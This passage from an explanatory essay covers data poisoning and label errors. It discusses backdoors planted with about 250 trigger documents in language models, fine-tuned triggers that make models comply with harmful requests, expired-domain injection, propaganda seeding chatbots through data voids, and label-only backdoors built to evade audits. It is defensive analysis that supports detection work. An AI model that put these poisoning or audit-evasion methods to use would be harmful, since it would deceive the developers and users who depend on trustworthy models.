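Group size also mattered, but not as the simple theory predicts. The smallest groups were the hardest to poison, with average damage of only about 4 percentage points for comments and 9 for photographs. Large groups suffered heavy damage whatever the size of the model. Model size mattered most for groups in between, such as a set of 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhism. Poisoning lowered accuracy on this group by 2 points in the smallest language model tested and by 82 points in a larger one.

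Memorisation probably explains why tiny groups are hard to poison. A network can memorise a few wrong labels as individual exceptions without changing its predictions for new members of the group. Gupta and colleagues similarly suggest that the models did not generalise the planted behaviour to every member of a small group.

The attacker changed more labels in larger groups, so the greater damage there does not make large groups the best targets. At two wrong labels for each correct one, an attacker changes about 209 labels in the group of 314 comments and about 3,694 in a group of 5,541. The average damage was 48 points in the smaller group and 79 in the larger one, so each changed label did far more damage in the smaller group. An attacker who can change only a limited number of labels would do best with a small group that is still large enough for the model to learn as a group. *Fragile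 Giants* concludes that underrepresented groups are at particular risk, which fits its results for mid-sized groups but not for the smallest.

People defined all of these groups by features such as hair colour or the subject of a comment. According to Gupta and colleagues, Jagielski and colleagues found that attacks work better on groups whose members the network represents as similar. A very small group of that kind might therefore be easier to poison than these experiments suggest.

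### Which single images are easiest to poison

Some attackers care about only one input, such as a photograph of a particular person. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that make a model give one chosen test image a chosen wrong label. The attacker altered up to 1% of the training images in ways people cannot see and left their labels correct. The paper argues that an average success rate over random targets is misleading. For 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, the average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in every trial and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

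They looked for a way to predict this difference from clean training alone. They trained a network 100 times for 40 passes through the data, tested it after each pass, and recorded how often it classified each test image correctly:

consistency = number of correct answers ÷ 4,000

Images with low consistency were easier to poison. Among aeroplanes, attacks succeeded 94% of the time on the 50 least consistent images but only 47% of the time on the 50 most consistent. The gap was smaller for some other categories. For dogs, attackers who could alter 1% of the training images succeeded more than 95% of the time on both kinds of image. When they could alter only 0.1%, they succeeded about 66% of the time on inconsistent images and 26% on consistent ones.

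The comparison probably overstates the effect of poisoning on inconsistent images, because a clean model already misclassifies some of them. In 1,135 of the 9,000 pairings of an image with a wrong label, the clean model gave the label the attacker wanted.

A finished model's confidence did not show which images were at risk. In a test on aeroplane images, the model's average confidence was 99.85% for one group and 99.99% for another, but attacks succeeded 47% of the time on the first group and 91% on the second. The second group had been less consistent during training.

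The prediction also failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories and only 500 training images in each. In one comparison, 25% of attacks on the least consistent images succeeded, compared with 66% on the most consistent. Xu and colleagues suspect that the networks had too few examples per category to learn properly. If so, the measure works worst where data are scarce, which is where developers would most like to use it. All of the attackers knew the training data and the network's design, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

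### A fixed number of documents

Language models train on far more text than any attacker could write. Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that text to poison a model, which would make poisoning less of a threat as models grow. For a large model, even 0.1% would be an enormous number of documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. A successful backdoor would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

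The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training data hardly mattered. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model but only 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo so that a trigger made them comply with harmful requests. Again, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

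The rarity of the trigger probably explains much of this. Suppose a document averages 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The 600-million-parameter model then trains on about 12 million documents and the 13-billion-parameter model on about 260 million. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one ordinary document in 10,000, it appears in 1,200 of the small model's ordinary documents and 26,000 of the large model's. Each of those documents trains the model to continue normally after the phrase, so the attacker would need more poisoned documents for the larger model. But if the phrase occurs in no ordinary document, nothing trains either model not to produce gibberish after it, however much clean text its makers add.

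The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" survived in language models for the same reason, although nobody planted it. Propagandists can exploit data voids in a similar way. A rare trigger also keeps the backdoor hidden. In the fine-tuning experiments, the models behaved normally even when a request contained a phrase that resembled the trigger.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the later stages of training that turn a raw language model into a safe assistant, and earlier studies are inconclusive. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also tested only simple behaviours. Making a model take harmful actions in a particular context might require more poisoned documents, or a number that grows with the model's size. The researchers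 also put the poisoned documents directly into the training set, while a real attacker would have to get them past any filters.

The result is still a strong reason to stop measuring this danger as a percentage. If 250 documents are enough at any scale, a larger collection does not dilute their effect, and it gives attackers more places to insert them.

Attackers can also exploit underrepresentation in a language model's training data without poisoning the data. Safety training usually includes fewer examples in less widely used languages, so models may refuse harmful requests less reliably in those languages.

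### Expired web domains

An attacker also needs a way to get material into the training data, and expired domain names can provide one. Many large image collections are distributed as a list of web addresses with a caption for each picture. Anyone training on the collection downloads the pictures from those addresses, perhaps years after its makers compiled the list. In the meantime, some website owners let their domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired name decides what appears at the old addresses.

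Carlini and colleagues showed that someone who bought expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used image indexes, according to Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) in *SAGE*. That is about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures listed in LAION-400M, or 70,000 of the roughly 700 million in COYO-700M. Souly and colleagues cite another estimate from the same work, that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a collection for training language models.

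These figures measure an opportunity that attackers may not have used. They show that attackers could plausibly obtain far more than 250 items, though the number needed to poison an image model may be different. The index is outdated, like a register that still lists a removed road sign, but here the change happened on someone else's server and an attacker can choose what replaces the original.

### Why rare records are easier to expose

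Some attackers want to learn about the training data instead of changing the model's behaviour. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set. Knowing this can be harmful in itself. If a hospital trained a model only on records of patients with a certain rare disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was included also learns that person's diagnosis.

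The attack relies on a difference between how a model treats records it trained on and records it did not, which is almost what Feldman's memorisation score measures. Suppose a model gives the correct answer for a common kind of record 99% of the time if it trained on that record and 98% of the time if it did not. An attacker who starts with even odds and sees a correct answer can raise the estimated chance of membership only to

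0.99 / (0.99 + 0.98) ≈ 50.3%

For a rare record that nothing else in the data resembles, the model might be correct 99% of the time after training on it and only 1% of the time otherwise. A correct answer then raises the attacker's estimate that the record was in the training data to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01), or 99%. A common record is harder to detect because many similar records would have taught the model the same answer without it.

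In another paper titled *SoK* (2026), about how attackers can help each other, Duddu, He and colleagues report that a longer tail in the training data makes models memorise particular records more. It also makes both membership inference and attribute inference more effective. In attribute inference, an attacker works out a sensitive detail such as a person's race. Repeated text is also more likely to reappear in a language model's output, as the experiments on duplicates showed, so rarity is not the only cause of exposure.

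If Feldman's theory is right, a model that does not memorise the record of a patient with a rare condition reveals less about that patient but may do worse on the next patient with the same condition.

An attacker can make the problem worse by adding unusual examples that lengthen the tail. Duddu and colleagues describe how one person could poison the data this way so that another can extract private information from the finished model. They also report that a longer tail makes models more vulnerable to adversarial examples, especially those from rare classes.

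## Can an accident in the data be told from an attack?

Investigators often cannot tell an accident from an attack by looking at the data alone. A photograph of a 50 speed limit sign labelled 80 looks the same whether an annotator chose the wrong label by mistake or a saboteur chose it deliberately. Investigators also need evidence about where the record came from, and even then they can disagree, as researchers do about chatbots that repeat Russian propaganda.

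### What counts as evidence

Evidence helps only when it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. By Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability,

odds of an attack after seeing the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there was an attack ÷ chance of the evidence if there was an accident)

In the earlier example, annotators picked the wrong menu item and labelled 50 photographs of a 50 speed-limit sign as 80. An attacker who wanted cars to speed would have chosen the same label, so the labels barely help to tell an accident from an attack. A careful attacker copies mistakes that annotators already make, to make an attack look like an accident. The amount of harm is also a poor guide, because honest errors, like those the annotators made in low sun, can do harm too.

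Errors that cluster around one outcome are suspicious only if honest annotators would be unlikely to make them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that plants 1,500 wrong labels among the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. In one version, 1,297 of the wrong labels were on trucks and 1,209 were "deer". A network trained on clean labels mistook only about 0.1% of trucks for deer, so this cluster looks odd. In another version, 1,416 of the wrong labels were on dogs and 1,499 were "cat". The clean network mistook about 6% of dogs for cats, and tired annotators might produce a similar cluster.

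It also helps to know who supplied a record and when it changed, but if attacks are rare, an accident may still be the more likely explanation. Suppose that all 50 wrong road-sign labels came from one new account on one night, and that half of all attacks but only one in 200 accidents would look like this. The evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by 100. If the odds were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, they are now 1 to 10, and an investigator who accused the account's owner would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

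*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes checking the origin of documents used by government chatbots, much as software developers check the origin of components. This can confirm who supplied a document, but not whether the supplier was honest or careful.

Motive is weaker evidence of an attack, because somebody gains from almost any error. Cloudflare is an obvious target, so its staff reasonably suspected an attack before they found the company's own mistake.

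### Chatbots and the Pravda network

Many chatbots search the web and write their answers from the pages they find. This works badly in a data void, a subject on which little reliable text exists, because the chatbot then draws on whatever has been published. Researchers first used the term for search engines.

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported an audit by their employer, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the network 33% of the time. Sadeghi and Blachez concluded that the network, which published 3.6 million articles in 2024, was aimed at AI models instead of human readers, a practice others call LLM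 grooming. As evidence of intent, they quoted John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who had told a conference there that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a very different result. The researchers put 13 questions to each of four chatbots, asking each question four times from each of two cities. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) confirmed a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers blamed data voids more than manipulation.

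Two other organisations have since run large tests. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, put 15 questions about the war in Ukraine to four chatbots in five languages. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports that 18% of the 300 answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. In 2026 the British think tank Demos tested claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Miller (2026), lead author of the Demos report, summarises it in *AI Manipulation*.

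| Test | Questions | Systems | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | On false claims that the Pravda network spread | 10 | Repeated the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13, some broad and some very narrow | 4 | Confirmed the claim | 5% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | The same | 4 | Cited a Pravda site | 8% |
| Maristany de las Casas | 15, from neutral to malicious | 4 | Cited any source attributed to the Russian state | 18% |
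| Miller | On 50 claims from one influence operation | 5 | Fulfilled the operation's aim | 16.6% |

### Why the figures differ

The choice of chatbots may explain part of the gap between 33% and 5%. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots, including all four brands in the later test and others such as Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Inflection's Pi, according to AIN's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other chatbots spread Russian propaganda* (2025). If the four had repeated false claims 5% of the time in NewsGuard's test too, the other six would have needed a rate of about 52% to bring the average to 33%. That rate seems too high for the choice of chatbots to explain the whole gap.

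The wording of the questions probably matters more. Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, and told the chatbot to begin with yes or no. NewsGuard's testers play roles, such as a worried parent or a voter. According to flyingpenguin's blog post *Haversack of RAG*, NewsGuard confirmed to Swiss reporters that it had written its prompts so that a chatbot only had to agree with the falsehood in them. Maristany de las Casas found that Russian state-attributed sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to questions that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view.

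The user's location seems to have had little effect. Alyukov and colleagues asked their questions in English from Manchester and Bern, and found no significant difference in how often chatbots confirmed false claims or cited Pravda, though chatbots cited sources controlled by the Russian state more often when asked from Bern. Language had little effect in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, but its five languages were all widely spoken. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, says other testers found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have fewer reliable texts to find.

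The dispute over scoring is harder to resolve. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. However, The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports separate NewsGuard figures: 33.5% of answers repeated the claims, 48.2% debunked them and 18.2% were inconclusive. Any mixing must therefore involve borderline answers. Outsiders cannot check how NewsGuard classified these because it published neither its full set of prompts nor its scoring rules.

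The smaller figure is easier to check, and NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the larger one, since it sells AI companies a product that debunks false claims. But neither figure estimates how often ordinary users encounter propaganda, because the researchers all chose subjects where they expected to find it.

### How strong is the case for data voids?

Alyukov and colleagues base their explanation on which questions led to Pravda links. The three broad questions led to none, and all 34 links came from questions about narrow claims that mainstream news had hardly covered, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

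This evidence is weaker than the total of 34 links makes it seem. The study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, shows that the links came from just five pairings of a question with a chatbot. Copilot accounts for four of those pairings and 28 of the links. For three questions, it cited Pravda in all eight answers, so the repeated answers add little information. If five of the 13 questions were picked at random, none of the three broad ones would be included about one time in five.

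The links also explain few of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that confirmed a false claim, and it never cited Pravda. It may have relied on other websites or its training data, or invented its answers. Alyukov and colleagues consider invention unlikely because several chatbots confirmed the same claims, but they did not test for it.

Even a perfect match between Pravda links and obscure subjects would not rule out manipulation. Planted text is most effective where little other text contradicts it, as with the rare triggers that Souly and colleagues tested, which weakens the argument that successful grooming should make chatbots cite Pravda on all kinds of subjects. Patil cites similar work on the documents that chatbots search, in which as few as ten planted passages, 0.04% of the collection, reached a retrieval success rate of 98.2%. An accident and an attack would therefore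 both produce more Pravda links on obscure subjects, so finding them there hardly helps to tell the two apart.

### Filling a void on purpose

A chatbot's false answer can result from both manipulation and a data void, when someone plants a false claim and the chatbot picks it up because there is little reliable information on the subject.

In Sadeghi's example, Russian state media reported the death of a Danish F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen after a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. The Danish military denied having any such instructor. Whoever invented him created the void as well as the story that filled it, since the name had previously belonged online to an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to America. Chatbots could find almost nothing else under that name, and several repeated the story as fact.

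Crovitz, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, accepts that data voids play a role, and says in *'Data Voids' Cause AI Models to Spread Russian Disinformation* that misinformation is often the only news AI models can access. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids. They doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject, whereas a network targeting voids would concentrate on obscure topics. This is a fair argument against careful targeting, but a network that publishes millions of articles doesn't need to know where the voids are, since some of its articles will fill them by chance.

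Counting Pravda links also misses claims that reach chatbots by other routes. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network cited on Wikipedia and in user-written notes on X. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but repeated the same narratives from other propaganda sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found only two Pravda links in its test. In a 2026 test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots cited the network for two of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*. Direct citations therefore seem rare, but they are a poor measure of how far the claims have spread.

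Demos looked for evidence of intent in the websites themselves. The researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). Of the answers, 16.6% fulfilled the operation's aim, and another 30.9% discussed its claims without flagging the source. The rest, about half, rejected or rebutted the claims, according to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*. OpenAI replied that its model in the test had since been retired and had never been part of ChatGPT.

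Miller says that 98% of the operation's pages allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. flyingpenguin objects that the setting behind this claim is the default in a common website plugin, and that Demos's own site and the Euronews article have it too. The Euronews page does contain the setting. Ordinary publishers use it too, so it is very weak evidence of targeting. But the operation also spread its material across many sites so that one source looked like several, which is much harder to explain as an accident.

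The blog post is a polemic, and its suggestion that the models reproduced the claims from their training data is less convincing. The answers cited the operation's material through 437 different links, which suggests that at least some relied on web searches.

Documents from inside a campaign would be better evidence of intent than any count of answers. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* refers to leaked Russian plans called "Project 2026". If genuine, they could show what the planners wanted, though not whether the plans worked. Dougan's speech has the same limit. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

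### Backdoors that nobody planted

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and report an attack that never happened. A natural backdoor is a trigger that clean data contain by chance. Suppose most photographs of "give way" signs come from a district where the council puts a small yellow tag on every signpost. The recogniser may learn to associate the tag with "give way", and then anyone can make it misread a 50 sign by adding a tag. The silence at the start of the ASVspoof recordings could act as a similar trigger.

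Some backdoor scanners search for a small change that makes a model give the same answer to many different inputs. Such a scanner could find and report the yellow tag. The weakness would be real, but the council's maintenance staff would have caused it.

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), Wenger and colleagues searched public image collections for everyday objects that often appear beside the things being classified. They found many that could serve as triggers if someone changed the labels, so an attacker would not need to add any pictures. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao and colleagues looked for triggers that work without any tampering and reported 315 in 56 models downloaded from the internet. Scanners designed for planted backdoors detected at most 65 of these, so such scanners can wrongly flag a model as attacked and still miss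 most of the weaknesses.

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) shows that, without assumptions about the clean data, a planted trigger cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature. Better scanners therefore cannot fully solve this problem. To identify a yellow tag on a signpost as a trigger, for example, a scanner would need the assumption that such tags do not belong there.

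### Do audits for honest mistakes find planted ones?

FLIP, the attack Dey and Islam studied, plants a backdoor by changing only the labels, so every picture in the training set is genuine. The attacker chooses wrong labels that will push a network towards the state it would reach with an ordinary backdoor. After training on the truck-and-deer version, a network classified 99.7% of trucks as deer when a faint wave pattern covered the picture. Its accuracy on normal pictures fell by only about three percentage points.

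They tested whether methods for finding label errors could stop this. One was confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues had used to find honest mistakes. Another compared each picture's label with those of the 20 most similar pictures. A third checked whether a picture was closer to the average of another category than to the average of its own. For each pair of categories, they used each method to delete the same number of suspicious pictures, between 5 and 6% of the collection, and then trained a new network on the rest.

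| Method | Trucks with the pattern classified as deer | Dogs with the pattern classified as cats |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Confident learning | 51.3% | 67.3% |
| Labels of similar pictures | 8.6% | 53.6% |
| Category averages | 0.2% | 25.7% |
| Clean labels, for comparison | 0.1% | 6.1% |

Methods for finding accidental errors can therefore also find planted ones, but they may miss enough of them for the attack to work. A good detection score did not guarantee protection. On dogs and cats, confident learning had a slightly higher area under the curve than the category averages (0.959 against 0.951), yet the attack succeeded more than twice as often after confident learning as after the category averages. The area under the curve depends on how all 50,000 pictures are ranked, but only the top-ranked ones are deleted.

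The choice of network used to measure similarity between pictures mattered even more. In the dog-and-cat version, when the network had been trained on the poisoned labels, comparing the labels of similar pictures gave an area under the curve of 0.546, close to guessing. The score rose to 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image model that had not been trained on those labels. A network trained on the wrong labels learns to group the mislabelled dogs with cats, so their labels no longer stand out.

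The audits did worse against an attacker who knew how they worked and avoided labels that would look suspicious. On dogs and cats, checking against category averages then caught only 1.4% of the planted labels, while checking against similar pictures caught 58.5%. Such an attacker can hide planted labels where categories overlap. For 265 of the dog pictures, at least half of the most similar pictures were labelled "cat", so labelling these dogs as cats would look like an ordinary mistake. No truck picture had that large a share of its most similar pictures labelled "deer".

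Dey and Islam used one image collection, one network design and one working trigger. DINOv2 was probably trained on pictures like those in CIFAR-10, so it might do worse on medical scans. None of the audits identifies who made a wrong label, and they would flag an annotator's honest mistake for the same reasons as a wrong label planted by an attacker.

### When the cause matters

Knowing the cause matters most for deciding what else to check. If a labeller picked the wrong menu option by accident, the makers of the road-sign recogniser should redesign the menu and recheck the 50 and 80 signs. If the cause was sabotage, they should recheck everything the same person supplied, including records that look correct, and preserve the logs. The cause may also determine who is liable, since the law treats carelessness and sabotage differently.

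The distinction also affects what to expect next. An uncorrected menu will keep producing errors at about the same rate, but an attacker will try something else. Sadeghi notes that the Pravda network keeps adding domains, so a list of blocked sites soon becomes outdated. Maristany de las Casas nevertheless recommends blocking or labelling Russian state-attributed sources, while Alyukov and colleagues put more weight on publishing reliable information where it is missing.

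The immediate repair may be the same for an accident and an attack. Correcting a wrong label removes the error whoever made it. A reliable page stating that Denmark had no F-16 instructor called Jepp Hansen gives chatbots a more accurate source to find, whether the story about him began as a lie or a reporter's mistake.

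## How can data faults be found and repaired?

Most methods for finding data faults flag training examples whose labels contradict a model's predictions. These methods catch many scattered wrong labels, but they often flag rare correct examples and examples planted by an attacker too. Developers should correct a wrong label, collect more examples like a rare one and delete a planted one. A method that confuses these three cases can repair one fault and make another worse.

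### Confident learning, worked by hand

The audit of ten test sets used confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019). It compares each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that example, because a model that did may have memorised a wrong label and would then predict that same label. To get these predictions, developers split the collection into parts, train a model on all but one, and use it to predict the labels of the part left out, repeating this until every example has a prediction.

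The table shows invented predictions for ten photographs of road signs. A real collection would be far larger, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Photograph | Label | Probability of 50 | Probability of 80 | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50 |
| C | 50 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 50 |
| D | 50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50 |
| E | 50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | **80** |
| F | 80 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 80 |
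| G | 80 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 80 |
| H | 80 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 80 |
| I | 80 | 0.55 | 0.45 | neither |
| J | 80 | 0.75 | 0.25 | **50** |

Each class has a threshold, which is the average probability of that class among the photographs that carry its label:

threshold for 50 = (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85 + 0.80 + 0.10)/5 = 0.72

threshold for 80 = (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.75 + 0.45 + 0.25)/5 = 0.65

A photograph counts as a class if its probability for that class reaches the class's threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, it counts as the class with the highest probability. E is labelled 50 but counts as 80, and J is labelled 80 but counts as 50, so the method flags both. A simpler rule that used the model's most likely answer would also flag I, but confident learning does not, because I's probability of 0.55 is below the threshold of 0.72. Separate thresholds matter because models are often more confident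 about some classes than others, for example when one class is much more common.

The method also uses the counts to estimate the error rate. Of the five photographs labelled 50, four count as 50 and one as 80. Of the five labelled 80, only four count, three as 80 and one as 50, so the method scales these counts up to a total of five, giving 3.75 and 1.25. Adding the 1 and the 1.25 gives an estimate of 2.25 wrong labels in ten.

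A reviewer can check E and J, or a program can delete them. After deletion, Northcutt and colleagues give the remaining examples extra weight to make up for the lost ones. The estimated number of true 50 signs is 4 + 1.25 = 5.25, and four of them had the right label, so each remaining 50 sign gets a weight of 5.25/4, or about 1.3.

Confident learning provably identifies the wrong labels exactly if the chance of a label being wrong depends only on the true class, the right label is the most likely one, and the model's errors are too small to push a probability across a threshold. Human annotators break the first condition. For the low-sun photographs of speed-limit-50 signs, half of which are labelled 80, a model would give 50 and 80 a probability of about 0.5 each. Both probabilities are below their thresholds, so confident learning would flag none of the 50 wrong labels.

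The method outperformed seven others on CIFAR-10, but the researchers had flipped labels by class for that test, which is the pattern of error the method assumes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the method's results on CIFAR-10 did not match well with the errors that people recognise. The method is most useful for giving reviewers a short list to check and for finding confusion between whole categories. In ImageNet, for example, it estimated that 645 pictures of missiles were labelled as the broader category "projectile".

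### Using the order in which a network learns

Networks learn shared patterns before they memorise exceptions, so developers can also check labels by tracking when the network's answers start to match them. Suppose they train the recogniser for 40 passes through the data and record its answer for every photograph after each pass. For an ordinary photograph, the answer matches the label almost from the start. For a clear 50 sign mislabelled as 80, the answer might not match until the network memorises the label in pass 31, which gives the photograph a score of 10 matching passes out of 40. This adds little work, since the developers have to train the network anyway.

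This method misses many of the low-sun errors because they form a pattern that the network can learn early. A correctly labelled snowy sign can also get as low a score as a mislabelled sign.

Xu and colleagues used a consistency measure to predict which test images are easy to poison. It relies on similar records but requires the correct label. They found that the frequency of a network's most common answer across many passes and training runs is a good substitute and needs no label. Developers can therefore measure this frequency for unlabelled inputs and give extra protection to those with unstable answers.

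### Correcting the loss instead of the labels

If developers know how often annotators confuse two signs, they can allow for it during training without finding the individual errors. Suppose annotators label 1% of 50 signs as 80 and never make the opposite mistake. For a photograph, let q be the probability that the network gives to 80, with the remaining 1 − q going to 50. The network's prediction for the sign then implies a prediction for the *label*:

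probability of the label 80 = q + 0.01 × (1 − q)

The training program computes the loss from this corrected probability. With the ordinary loss, the network did best by giving clear 50 signs a 1% probability of being 80, to match the 1% that were wrongly labelled 80. With the corrected loss, it does best at q = 0, with full confidence that the sign shows 50, because the formula already accounts for the wrong labels.

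When there are more than two classes, the program uses the full matrix T of label-flip probabilities. Developers can estimate T using the counts from confident learning or a sample that experts have relabelled.

The correction does not prevent memorisation, so developers still need to stop training early or otherwise limit the network. It also assumes one error rate for the whole class. In low sun, half the labels are 80, and the corrected loss is lowest when q is 49.5%, hardly better than 50%. An attacker who knows about the correction can exploit this assumption by placing all the wrong labels in one subpopulation.

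### Filling a coverage gap

None of these methods can supply examples of a situation that the data leave out. The most direct repair is to collect them. At the original rate of 20 snowy signs per 100,000 photographs, the survey cars would need to take 2.5 million photographs to record 500 snowy signs. In a town where snow covers half the signs in January, they would need to take about 1,000 that month. The makers also need snowy signs for testing, and by Hoeffding's inequality, 185 are enough to estimate the error rate on such signs to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence.

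New examples help only if the network generalises from them. The weather networks generalised from examples of cyclones, but KataGo did not from rings of stones.

Where collecting more rare examples is too slow or expensive, developers can give the existing ones more weight. If each of the 20 snowy photographs counts 1,000 times, together they count as much as 20,000 ordinary ones. This also magnifies errors, so one wrong label among the 20 has as much influence as 1,000 wrong labels among ordinary photographs.

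Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the emphasis during training. Developers first assign every example to a group, such as "clear" or "snowy". They then look for the parameters θ that give

the smallest possible value of max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on the training examples in group g. Suppose one network has a loss of 0.05 on clear signs and 2.0 on snowy ones, and another has 0.08 and 0.5. Ordinary training prefers the first, because snowy signs barely affect the average. Group DRO prefers the second, because its worst group has a loss of 0.5 instead of 2.0.

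*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) explains that minimising the loss on the worst group also minimises the loss on the worst possible mixture of groups. The average loss on any mixture cannot exceed the loss on its worst group, so a guarantee that holds for every group also holds for any mixture of them, including data from a town full of snow.

That reasoning applies to new data only if the network does about as well on new examples as on its training examples. A large network can memorise all 20 snowy signs and bring every group's training loss almost to zero, yet still misread new snowy signs. Group DRO then has nothing left to improve. The paper shows that large networks therefore need strong regularisation, which limits how closely they can fit the training data.

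Wrong labels can also make group DRO concentrate on the wrong group. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that if one group has far more label noise than the others, the model either fits the noise or keeps a higher loss on that group. If the low-sun 50 signs form a group, its average loss cannot fall below 0.69 without memorisation. Group DRO would keep concentrating on this group because its loss is higher, and would neglect snowy signs with a loss of 0.5, even though more training could help with those.

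### The conflict between cleaning and coverage

Group DRO needs group labels, which developers often lack. Some methods therefore guess which examples belong to neglected groups by looking for those that are hard to learn. Many poisoning filters also look for unusual examples, but delete them.

In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of method on data that contained both rare groups and poisoned examples. One dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of faces, which a network sorts into blond and not blond, and its smallest group is blond men. The other, Waterbirds, has 4,795 training pictures of land birds and water birds, and its smallest group is water birds on a land background.

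Just Train Twice, a method for improving accuracy on rare groups, first trains a deliberately limited network and notes which training examples it gets wrong. It then trains a second network with extra copies of those examples. Another method, GEORGE, clusters examples by the network's internal representation of them and applies group DRO to the clusters. By contrast, a filter called EPIC repeatedly removes examples that push the network's parameters in an unusual direction.

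Researchers planted backdoor examples in CelebA that made up 1% of the training set. Just Train Twice selected 96.7% of the blond men for extra copies, as intended, but also 99.9% of the planted examples. It selected only 9.8% of the examples from well-represented groups.

The researchers then compared each method with an ideal version, in which they manually stopped the first two methods from giving planted examples more weight and stopped EPIC from deleting genuine examples of rare groups.

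| Method | Collection | What they measured | Ideal version | Normal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | CelebA | Backdoor success | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| Just Train Twice | Waterbirds | Backdoor success | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| GEORGE | Waterbirds | Backdoor success | 0.4% | 15.8% |
| EPIC | CelebA | Accuracy on the worst group | 54.8% | 40.5% |
| EPIC | Waterbirds | Accuracy on the worst group | 59.0% | 55.8% |

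The usual scores would not have revealed either problem in CelebA. With Just Train Twice, accuracy on the worst group was about 79% whether or not the method had strengthened the backdoor. With EPIC, overall accuracy was about 94% in both versions, although accuracy on the worst group had fallen by 14 percentage points. The loss on Waterbirds is less certain because results varied by several points between the three runs. The CelebA filtering experiment used a random tenth of the collection, so the loss may differ on the full set.

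Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found that combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem. A filter strict enough to remove most of the harmful poisoned examples also removed too many rare examples for the other method to help, while a filter loose enough to keep the rare examples left enough poisoned ones for the other method to amplify.

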